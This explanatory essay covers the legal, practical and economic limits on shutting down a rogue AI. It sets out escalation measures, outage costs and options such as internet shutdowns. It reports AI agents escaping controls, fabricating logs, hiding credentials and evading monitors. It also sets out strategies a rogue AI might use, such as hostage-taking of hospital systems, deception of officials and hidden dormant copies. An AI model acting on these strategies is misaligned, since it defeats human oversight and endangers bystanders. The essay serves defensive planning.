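# Legal and Collateral-Damage Limits on Stopping a Rogue AI

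## What does it take to stop an AI that has escaped control?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator and that they can no longer reliably stop. The defenders responsible for stopping one would be the developer's security staff, cloud companies, government agencies, courts, and whatever AI tools these people use.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull. Whether defenders can stop a particular system depends mainly on where its copies are running and who has the right to interfere with those machines.

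### What there is to switch off

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, and that each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, to pursue a goal over many steps.

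The computing power is in data centres. The Rockefeller Institute's *Cloud, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026) describes racks of general processors and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do AI's heavy computation, connected by fibre-optic cable and constantly cooled. Large battery systems and backup generators keep the machines running when the grid fails, and they work equally well when an official cuts the power deliberately.

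Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Bengio and colleagues put the main phase of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, because the model has to process billions or trillions of examples. Running the finished model, called inference or serving, only requires hardware that can hold its fixed weights and compute one response at a time. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs many machines to serve them, but a single copy does not. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that a dangerous system could therefore run in many more places than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder to spot.

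*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason for more optimism. It grants that people can copy models and smuggle chips, but points out that a deployment drawing hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers and cooling, and cannot be moved unnoticed. This is a good argument about systems that need such scale to be dangerous, but it has little force against an agent that can do its damage with a few copies.

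Copies can end up beyond the developer's reach in several ways. Some developers publish their weights, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can then recall them, because people who have downloaded the file keep it even if the hosting site takes it down. Other developers license a model to a customer who runs it on separate hardware. Thieves might also take the weights, though no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

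Finally, the system might copy itself. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. Models of that period could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But these findings are a poor guide to what current systems cannot do, because they predate a 2026 incident in which, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

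### Losing control, and merely having trouble

Loss of control occurs when human oversight no longer adequately constrains a general-purpose AI system. Colgan and colleagues take this definition from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation RAND. The report adds that the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic.

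Other definitions are stricter. Bengio and colleagues require that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that is closer to a practical test: the operator can neither prevent the unwanted outcomes nor return the system to an earlier safe state.

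The choice matters because if control counts as lost only when nobody can get it back, defenders have nothing left to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds its framework on this point, calling for a response plan where recovery is extremely costly and prevention where it is impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Questions about lawful authority and harm to bystanders arise mostly in the bounded cases, where stopping the AI is hard but still possible.

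People can also lose control of AI gradually, without any system escaping. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do or because they trust the results. Active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes oversight, is the kind that calls for an emergency shutdown.

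Misuse and ordinary malfunction are different problems from an AI that has escaped control. As Colgan and colleagues put it, both have owners whom the authorities can order to act. The police can arrest a criminal who directs an AI agent, and when an agent misbehaves on its owner's computer, the owner usually wants it to stop. Summer Yue, who works on agent safety at Meta, watched an agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her repeated instructions to stop before she shut it off (Fortune, 2026). This was a malfunction because the off switch still worked.

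Loss of control can overlap with misuse and malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. This would begin as misuse, but arresting the culprit would not stop the software. The system doesn't have to be scheming, either. Stix and colleagues count malfunction without a misaligned goal as a possible trigger, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, even if the AI doesn't gain it. Defenders mainly need to know whether anyone responsible for the system can still shut it off.

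### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues order the available responses in six steps of escalation. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Measure | Who holds the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer; the firm deploying the system |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer; cloud provider |
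| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic; internet exchanges; colocation operators |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility; grid operator; government |

The first three rungs are mainly narrow measures aimed at particular accounts, copies or machines. From the fourth rung on, the measures are usually broad and disable infrastructure that other people share. The power to act also passes from the people who know the system best to people who may never have heard of it.

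Monitoring fails if the system hides what it is doing or if nobody is watching closely enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists evidence that AI systems can conceal their actions and fabricate data to deceive an operator. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. The attacks were specially designed, so these results don't show how often the monitor would catch everyday misbehaviour, but a rogue AI would presumably also try to evade detection.

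Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords, access tokens and accounts an agent uses to reach other systems. Commercial tools can do this, including one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that Axios says can halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account and then block the credentials the agent needs. But Colgan and colleagues point out that an agent may hold credentials no human knows about, which nobody could then revoke. They report that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

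Shutting down the model is the strongest measure a developer has, and it may be enough if the model runs only on the developer's own servers. It won't stop the AI once copies are running elsewhere.

Defenders must then turn to the data-centre operator, who can switch off the machines but may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but it would take time. Forcibly disconnecting the data centre from the internet avoids the operator, but the centre may have many routes to the internet, owned by many private companies, and missing one would leave the agent connected. Colgan and colleagues also judge the legal powers for forcing disconnection ill-suited, untested, or both.

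The last resort is to cut the data centre's power. This may not stop the agent, because backup power can keep the facility running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection, or because the agent may be using computers outside US jurisdiction. Ordering a power cut also raises separate legal obstacles.

Treating these rungs as independent safeguards would be a mistake. If, for illustration, each of the first five failed one time in ten and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. If one common cause could defeat them all, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Colgan and colleagues give reasons to expect a common cause. They list four ways defenders might be driven to the last rung: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has turned the system's own credentials and monitoring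 against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable AI could bring about any of these by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues describe all four at once as the situation "an adversarial system would try to arrange".

Even the right level of intervention may not be enough. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts the incident, from threat neutralisation, which removes the system before services are restored. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, where a power cut in one building would not affect them, and start again once the restrictions lift. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their analysis: shutting an agent down is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than defenders can detect it and issue an order.

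### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues describe an invented but fairly ordinary business arrangement to show how the rungs can fail. A developer keeps its model's weights closed but licenses them for private deployment. A mid-sized firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where many customers rent space for computing equipment.

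The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the fine-tuned agent or its hardware, so the third rung, model shutdown, is unavailable even before anything goes wrong. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship until no complete inventory of its access exists, so revocation fails as well. It begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. Throughout, it supplies the firm with falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing.

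That leaves the colocation operator. Its customer is paying and has a verified account, and the operator has no obvious reason to doubt the customer's clean logs. If the operator refuses to act, defenders must turn to a court, or to the network companies and the utility.

In the example, hundreds of victims have their own security teams, and it is hard to believe that none would notice an intruder for weeks. But noticing an intruder is much easier than tracing it to an AI agent on a particular rack, and persuading the rack's owner to switch it off is harder still. The example is deliberately modest in scale. The paper suggests that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency, but they would be expected to follow the rules when dealing with a moderately dangerous system in a known building.

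### Harm, authority and delay

Three restraints hold defenders back in a case like this. The most visible is collateral damage, the harm that a countermeasure does to people and services other than the rogue AI. Switching off the colocation site would also take its other tenants offline. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with British foreign ministry officials, points out that people who depend on a system have a reason to resist its removal. Collateral damage would restrain defenders even if the law allowed any countermeasure.

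A lack of legal authority can be an obstacle even when stopping the AI would harm no one. A security team that found a rogue copy on a stranger's idle server might be able to delete it without inconveniencing anyone, but might still have no right to touch the machine. The same essay asks who the "we" in its title is. For electricity in the United States, Colgan and colleagues answer that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

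The remaining restraint is response time, which runs from the start of an escape to the moment a countermeasure takes effect. It consists of detection, decision and execution. Decision delay is the time people take to establish what is happening and obtain authority to act. A measure can be lawful and harmless and still come too late because nobody was sure it was warranted. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Axios reports that OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause its own agents' activity when its monitor raises an alarm, unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

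In practice the restraints compound each other, because both add delay. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable, which implies that fear of collateral damage will slow the decision. A court order might eventually supply missing legal authority, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that the process could last long enough for the agent to copy itself to another site.

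## Are defenders bound by limits that a rogue AI can ignore?

Law and concern for bystanders would handicap defenders less if a rogue AI were subject to them too. Several writers on AI safety think it would not be, and that it might therefore defeat defenders who were otherwise its equals. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rogue AI does not have to obey the law or spare bystanders.
2. Defenders have to do both, and so does any AI they use.
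3. Ignoring these limits gives a rogue AI useful options that defenders cannot match.
4. Nothing else evens the contest: the AI has no comparable limits of its own, and the law gives defenders no comparable help.

### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the debate was about influence in general and hardly concerned the law. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from people's) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. The name comes from game theory, where one player can sometimes copy, or "steal", the other's winning strategy. If the assumption held, people who controlled 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 99% of the influence, and a rogue AI would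 gain nothing by being ruthless.

Christiano told a commenter, Wei Dai, that he was making the assumption for the sake of argument, and his post lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, keeping an AI safe may make it less capable, people may fail to coordinate, and wars and pandemics hurt people more than machines. Wei Dai added that people make mistakes, that an AI that defers to its users will act on those mistakes, and that nobody can copy a strategy too complex to understand. Christiano replied that users could give their AI very broad instructions, such as to acquire influence they can use later, and leave the details to it. But he conceded that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

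Legal limits fit this scheme as another exception, because defenders may fully understand a strategy and have the means to carry it out but be forbidden to use it.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes listed advantages that out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have over good AGI. AGI here means AI that can figure things out and get things done across most fields, as people can. In the passage, which the commenter Max Ra quoted back to him, Byrnes wrote that out-of-control AGIs could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and that they would not have to coordinate many humans with different beliefs and goals. That October, in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, he doubted that well-behaved AGIs would reliably protect the world from a badly behaved one, partly because the people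 in charge of them would stay within laws and norms.

Max Ra asked whether out-of-control AGIs would have the advantage overall, and expected people to be "very hostile" to AGIs that lied, cheated and stole, or that nobody had verified to be good. The objection is reasonable, but hostility only helps if people can tell which systems deserve it, and an AI that behaved well until it was ready to seize control would give them little cause for alarm.

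*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest legal version of this argument. It argues that a defensive AI does what its human controllers want, and that these people or organisations must obey the law or face liability, so the defensive AI cannot operate outside the law while its opponent can. The post uses this argument to question the suggestion by Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, that good AI will stop bad AI, since the good AI may not be allowed to.

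### Who is actually bound?

Legal penalties work on people because people want to keep their money and their liberty. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share these incentives. Sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power.

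Even a rogue AI that tries to preserve itself has little reason to obey the law unless defenders can credibly promise to spare it in return. A threat changes behaviour only if good behaviour would avert it, and defenders intend to delete a rogue AI whether or not it has broken the law.

A rogue AI wouldn't necessarily be ruthless. It might defy its operator on one matter and still have inhibitions from its training, such as a reluctance to hurt people. The premise requires only that nothing outside the AI forces it to respect the law, and that seems right.

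Defenders are bound by limits, but the limits vary with the organisation they work for. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* lists five kinds of organisation that may lawfully fight bad actors: private security companies, the police, the army, the security services and a sovereign. A defensive AI would be bound by the same rules as the organisation it worked for, so a government's AI could do more than a company's.

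Legislators could also loosen the rules, though the post says this would probably be difficult. It predicts a public backlash against any AI that breaks the law. The backlash would grow with the AI's power, until the AI might have to take over the world to keep breaking the law even slightly. This seems overstated, because defenders would not be breaking the law if a legislature had authorised them to delete rogue copies from strangers' machines. The post's warning that looser rules might themselves threaten citizens is more convincing.

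Concern for bystanders is a harder limit to remove than the law. A legislature can make it legal to shut down a hospital's servers, but the patients will still suffer, and defenders are fighting the AI to protect people like them.

### What an unconstrained attacker gains

By ignoring legal limits, a rogue AI would most obviously gain computing power, since it could spread to any server it managed to break into. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that it could also use money from hacked accounts to hire people. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, adds that an escaped AI might take refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or run smaller and more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers.

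Theft would help the AI grow, but defenders can buy computers and hire staff legally, and would probably start with far more of both. Suppose defenders had a million advanced chips and the AI had stolen ten thousand. If Christiano's assumption held, the AI's 1% share would give it about 1% of the influence. Stolen machines are more useful to the AI for hiding than for growth, because defenders may need the owners' permission to act on them.

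An AI that controlled a hospital's or a utility's systems could hold the people who rely on them hostage by threatening to disable the systems if anyone interfered. Defenders have no equivalent threat, because they would be threatening the people they are trying to protect, and the AI might not care about those people. *Can't we just unplug it?* includes a capacity for defence among six properties that make a system hard to switch off, and notes that a system can hold weapons or cyber capabilities in reserve as a deterrent. An AI with 1% of the computing power could not outbuild its opponents, but it might hold enough hostages to make them hesitate.

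The AI could also protect itself without threatening anyone, by running where nobody wants to switch it off. Besides defence, the essay lists speed, imperceptibility, robustness, other people's dependence on the system, and the ability to expand. Developers have commercial reasons to build fast, robust systems that customers depend on, so an AI may already be hard to switch off before it does anything wrong. According to the essay, some of the earliest resistance will probably come from people who have become emotionally attached to an AI.

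*Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue, and says that they found reasons to dismiss each incident in which they saw AIs planning to steal their own weights. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause its agents after an alarm suggests that at least one company has become less complacent, though pausing an internal agent costs much less than withdrawing a product.

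A rogue AI can use the law as cover as well as ignore it. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' invented case committed fraud, but it kept running because its host firm was a customer in good standing. If a rogue AI's copies spread widely enough, defenders might be left with very broad measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, both of which would do enormous collateral damage.

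A rogue AI's remaining gain comes from deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack. The players learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. An AI that could plant evidence against a foreign government might turn that response against the wrong target.

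Defenders can deceive too, for instance by setting traps for intruders. But they also need courts, companies and the public to believe them, and being caught in a lie makes that harder. An AI whose only goal is to cause confusion can be caught more often and still succeed.

So the premise that lawlessness gives a rogue AI unmatched options is true of hostages, largely true of deception, and mostly false of resources. Whether those options would be enough to win depends partly on whether attacking or defending is easier. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that attackers often have the edge because defenders must secure many vulnerabilities, while an attacker needs only one. It also states a "single domain theorem": if the AI can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, success in the others won't save the defenders.

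Suppose there were six such domains and defenders had an independent 90% chance of holding each one. Their chance of holding all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so they would lose nearly half the time.

The weak point is the condition "sufficient for a takeover", which few single domains clearly meet. Breaking into many computers, for example, is a serious crime but not a takeover. The post itself rates biology as strongly favourable to attackers and cybersecurity as moderately so, but it finds four other areas unclear or dependent on context and calls all of these assessments speculative. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber defence has the advantage and nine that offence does, and did not try to decide between them.

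### The limits on the AI itself

While a rogue AI is weak, it has to stay hidden, so its actions are limited too. Every break-in, false identity and hired accomplice could expose it. If it needed 50 such steps, each with an independent 2% risk of exposure, its chance of completing them all unnoticed would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Stealing adds to the risk because victims have a reason to investigate. Max Ra's point about a hostile environment is most convincing here. However, the AI would survive exposure if defenders could not find every copy, and it would no longer need secrecy once it was strong enough to act openly.

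The AI also needs chips and money. Running many copies takes a lot of advanced chips, which are scarce and which governments could track more closely once alarmed. Copies small enough to run on ordinary stolen computers would probably be less capable. Renting better machines takes money, and banks can freeze the accounts used to pay for them.

A rogue AI also has reason to avoid destroying the infrastructure it runs on. Byrnes's list of things that an out-of-control AGI could cause includes blackouts and wars, but a blackout would also stop the AI's own machines in the affected area once their backup power ran out. Until it has robots that can maintain power stations and make chips, it needs people to do that work. A threat to destroy the whole electricity grid is therefore not very credible if the AI has nowhere else to run, while a threat against one hospital is much more believable because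 the AI doesn't need the hospital.

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* raises a less obvious limit on a rogue AI. Like its human developers, an AI designing a more capable successor could not be sure the successor would share its goals. The AI might judge the risk too great and flee with the abilities it already has. Copying itself would not create this problem, so the limit applies to the AI's capabilities but not to its number of copies.

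Human developers would meanwhile keep training better models, some of which could work for the defenders. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that a model expecting to be replaced within months might have to rebel at the first opportunity, even if it was far from sure of winning. If so, some AIs would act early, while they were still weak and lawful countermeasures were most likely to work.

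### How the law helps defenders

The law helps defenders as well as limiting them. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* acknowledges that a defensive AI may have legal access to money, manpower, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Courts can compel a company to hand over records or stop serving a customer, whereas a rogue AI would have to deceive or threaten the company. Defenders can also share information openly. A bank, a cloud provider and a hospital that each noticed something odd can discuss what they saw, while a rogue AI's copies have to keep their messages to each other secret.

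*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists social norms, law, police, armed forces and intelligence services among the mature institutions that prevent severe harm. The paper is discussing people who misuse AI, whom these institutions can arrest or deter directly. Against a rogue AI, they would have to work through the people and companies it depends on. For example, the threat of prison could deter someone whom the AI has offered money to install a server, even though it would have no effect on the AI itself.

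Obeying the law also makes defenders easier to recognise. If a company released an AI that broke into strangers' computers to look for rogue copies, the owners would find two unexplained intruders and have no good way of knowing which one to help. The rogue AI could even pose as the defender. Defenders who arrive through official channels are easier to verify and more likely to get help. Exempting a defensive AI from the law would also be dangerous, because it might go rogue and would already have permission to enter other people's machines.

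These advantages depend on a working government that controls the place where the AI is running. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars not fought between great powers make misaligned AI systems more likely to be deployed and given risky capabilities, in conditions where detecting and stopping them is difficult or costly. It acknowledges less evidence for this than for the other dangers it considers, but the difficulty of stopping them is plausible, since a court order is of little use in a city where nobody can safely deliver it.

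Legal powers may also depend on what the AI has done. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that if an AI could take over without acting illegally, nobody would be allowed to stop it. This claim is too strong for a rogue AI on a cooperative owner's machine, because the owner can switch it off even if it has done nothing illegal. The argument is stronger if the owner wants the AI to take over, but that is misuse rather than an AI going rogue, and the authorities at least have a person to pursue.

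### Which rogue AIs would benefit?

The premise that nothing else offsets a rogue AI's advantage is therefore the weakest of the four. A rogue AI has serious limits of its own, and the law gives defenders resources and allies that the AI would struggle to obtain. How much this helps defenders depends on how capable the AI is and where its copies are.

A weak AI would gain little from ignoring the law if its few copies ran on machines whose owners were willing to switch it off when defenders asked. At the other extreme, an AI far more capable than its opponents would probably win even if defenders could ignore every law. *Can we just pull the plug?* expects a superintelligent adversary to know its own vulnerabilities better than people do and to plan around them. Giving defenders more legal freedom would not help much against that planning.

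The asymmetry matters most when neither side has a large lead. Such a contest doesn't require anything like superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they outnumbered people and commanded more resources. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes an AI that is superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning, and that attacks during or shortly after its development.

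An AI of either kind would gain most from ignoring the rules if its copies were on uninvolved people's machines, it controlled something people could not do without, and it could do its damage before the defenders' legal powers took effect. If it had to grow slowly and in secret, the defenders would have time to use their greater resources and lawful authority.

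## How much harm would drastic countermeasures do, and when is it worth it?

Nobody has yet switched off a cloud region or a national network to stop an AI, so the harm from doing so has to be estimated. The closest evidence comes from accidents, wartime damage and governments that cut off their own citizens' internet access.

### Buildings and cloud regions

Even a power cut at a single site can disrupt hospitals. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main electricity supply to one of the three sites in Google's London cloud region. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that the fault, together with misconfigured control equipment, disrupted services for about six hours at banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses. Deliberately cutting a data centre's power would probably cause similar disruption.

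Losing a whole cloud region costs more. On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, lost much of its Northern Virginia region when an internal system that translates names into network addresses stopped responding. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. Parametrix, which insures companies against such outages, continuously tests the services of more than 7,000 online providers and has records of 3,000 earlier failures. About 30% of the providers had some trouble that day. The outage also affected some customers that had spread their systems over several regions, because many of AWS's global services rely on Northern Virginia for functions such as checking logins.

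Insurance industry estimates cover only insurers' losses. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cyber-risk modelling firm CyberCube expected insurers to lose between $38 million and $581 million. According to Insurance Business' *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*, CyberCube used software that simulates losses across an insurer's customers, and estimated that the outage affected about 70,000 organisations. If Parametrix's estimate of total losses is about right, the top of CyberCube's range looks too high, because insurers would be paying for nearly all of those losses. Most cyber policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours, and Parametrix expected most of the affected companies to receive no compensation.

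The outage was also milder than a deliberate shutdown of the region would be. The worst phase lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes and came at night in the United States. During the other critical phase, which lasted 7.5 hours, existing systems mostly ran but customers struggled to start new machines. Spreading the losses evenly over those ten hours gives $50 million to $65 million an hour, or roughly $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion for a full day. A complete shutdown on a working day would probably cost more.

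### Software that many companies share

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion in direct losses, so the cost to the whole economy must have been higher. An adviser to the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, put the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage brought much of the web to its knees*.

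CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but many of the crashed machines could not restart until a technician repaired them by hand. If defenders pushed an emergency tool onto millions of computers to remove a rogue AI, a mistake in that tool could do several billion dollars of damage even if they noticed it the same morning.

A larger outage than AWS's followed in November 2026, when a network upgrade and a hidden software bug disrupted Microsoft's email, document and messaging services. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in all. CyberCube thought insured losses would most likely stay below $100 million, while the insurance broker Acrisure expected $700 million. The low estimates are partly because many people found another way to work. The total economic cost was probably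 much larger but is hard to isolate. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated US losses of more than $6 billion, but this covers several technology failures, including ones that hit air travel and banking.

Some of this activity was only delayed. In Southern Illinois University's *SIU experts* (2026), the economist Kevin Sylwester says that if activity rebounds the next day, the overall effect will not be big. That is plausible for an email sent on Friday instead of Thursday, but less so for spoiled food or a cancelled operation, and the longer the disruption lasts, the less people can make up later.

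Haranas lists police departments, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that the Microsoft outage affected. In a real emergency, these organisations would be some of the defenders, so a broad countermeasure could slow the people who ordered it.

### A national internet shutdown

Governments deliberately shut down the internet quite often. A September 2026 report from the telecoms company Vodafone cites at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest number on record. Vodafone argues that shutdowns are becoming more costly and often fail to achieve what governments want. The company has a commercial interest in keeping networks on, but the count comes from the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners.

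Analysts usually estimate the cost of a national internet shutdown by multiplying the country's daily output by the share they believe depends on the internet. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or about $80 billion a day. If a shutdown stopped a tenth of that, it would cost $8 billion a day, or $40 billion over five days. The tenth is an assumption, and doubling it would double the estimate. The method also treats every day alike, although the first few hours probably cost less than the average and the fifth day more. Gruetzemacher expects disruptions lasting days to cause severe shocks to supply chains, which depend heavily on digital systems.

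### Why a deliberate shutdown differs from an accident

Engineers restore service as fast as they can after an accident, but defenders fighting a rogue AI would have to keep the machines off until, as Gruetzemacher advises, they had verified that it was gone. The harm would therefore depend on how long the search took, and an AI that hid well could make it very long. Governments that cut off their own citizens for political reasons show how open-ended shutdown orders can become. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) find in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns with no end date are increasing each year.

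Accidental outages also tend to leave the backups working. When one cloud region fails, well-prepared customers move to another, and the published losses already reflect that. Defenders may have to shut down the other region too if the AI could also move there.

Destroying a data centre's machines does much more harm than switching them off, because an orderly shutdown leaves the hardware intact. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. At the end of April, Amazon still expected the Emirati region to need several more months to recover (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026), and neither region could yet support customers' applications (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). Defenders who bombed a data centre to stop an AI could expect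 similar delays.

In an orderly shutdown, officials can also choose a quiet hour, exempt equipment that keeps patients alive, and warn customers to save their work. But an AI with access to customers' messages would see the warning too, and it could hide on any exempted machine. A defender who needs surprise will therefore have to accept much of the harm that an orderly shutdown would avoid.

The least harmful course is to withdraw only the dangerous model, where that is still possible. When a US government order took two leading models offline in June 2026, their users lost a service, but everyone else's computers kept running.

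### Measures with global reach

If copies of a rogue AI had spread around the world, switching off one region would not be enough. Vermeer considers an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government, and looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone. That leaves electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools, and excludes power cuts at particular data centres.

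To create an electromagnetic pulse, the United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each pulse would induce high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. However, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse might therefore leave the AI's servers intact and still wreck the power grid that everybody uses.

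Covering a large area with electromagnetic pulses would also take many nuclear weapons, because a single detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. These would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option.

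**A global internet shutdown.** One way to do this is for the biggest network companies to withdraw their routes, which means they stop telling other networks how to reach the addresses they serve. Haranas describes a small accidental version from February 2026, when a faulty clean-up job at Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for others, withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses and caused a six-hour outage. A global version would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of those are probably outside the United States.

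Another method is to attack the domain name system, which translates website and other names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more tractable because twelve organisations operate the system's 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find anything online, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so the measure might hurt people more than the AI.

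Physically unplugging the network would be harder to evade. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI. Defenders would then have to find the copies without the internet, while banks, traffic systems and public safety services also had trouble operating.

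**Specialised AI tools.** One of the two tools Vermeer discusses is "digital vermin", self-replicating programs that would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They would also take that power from the computers' owners. A built-in kill switch could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats it as optional. Without one, the vermin could outlast the emergency.

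A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. To win, it might need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it. But defenders could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer rates such tools as more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to clean up after other measures had contained the rogue AI, because they cannot immediately cut off its power or network access.

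### A break-even rule

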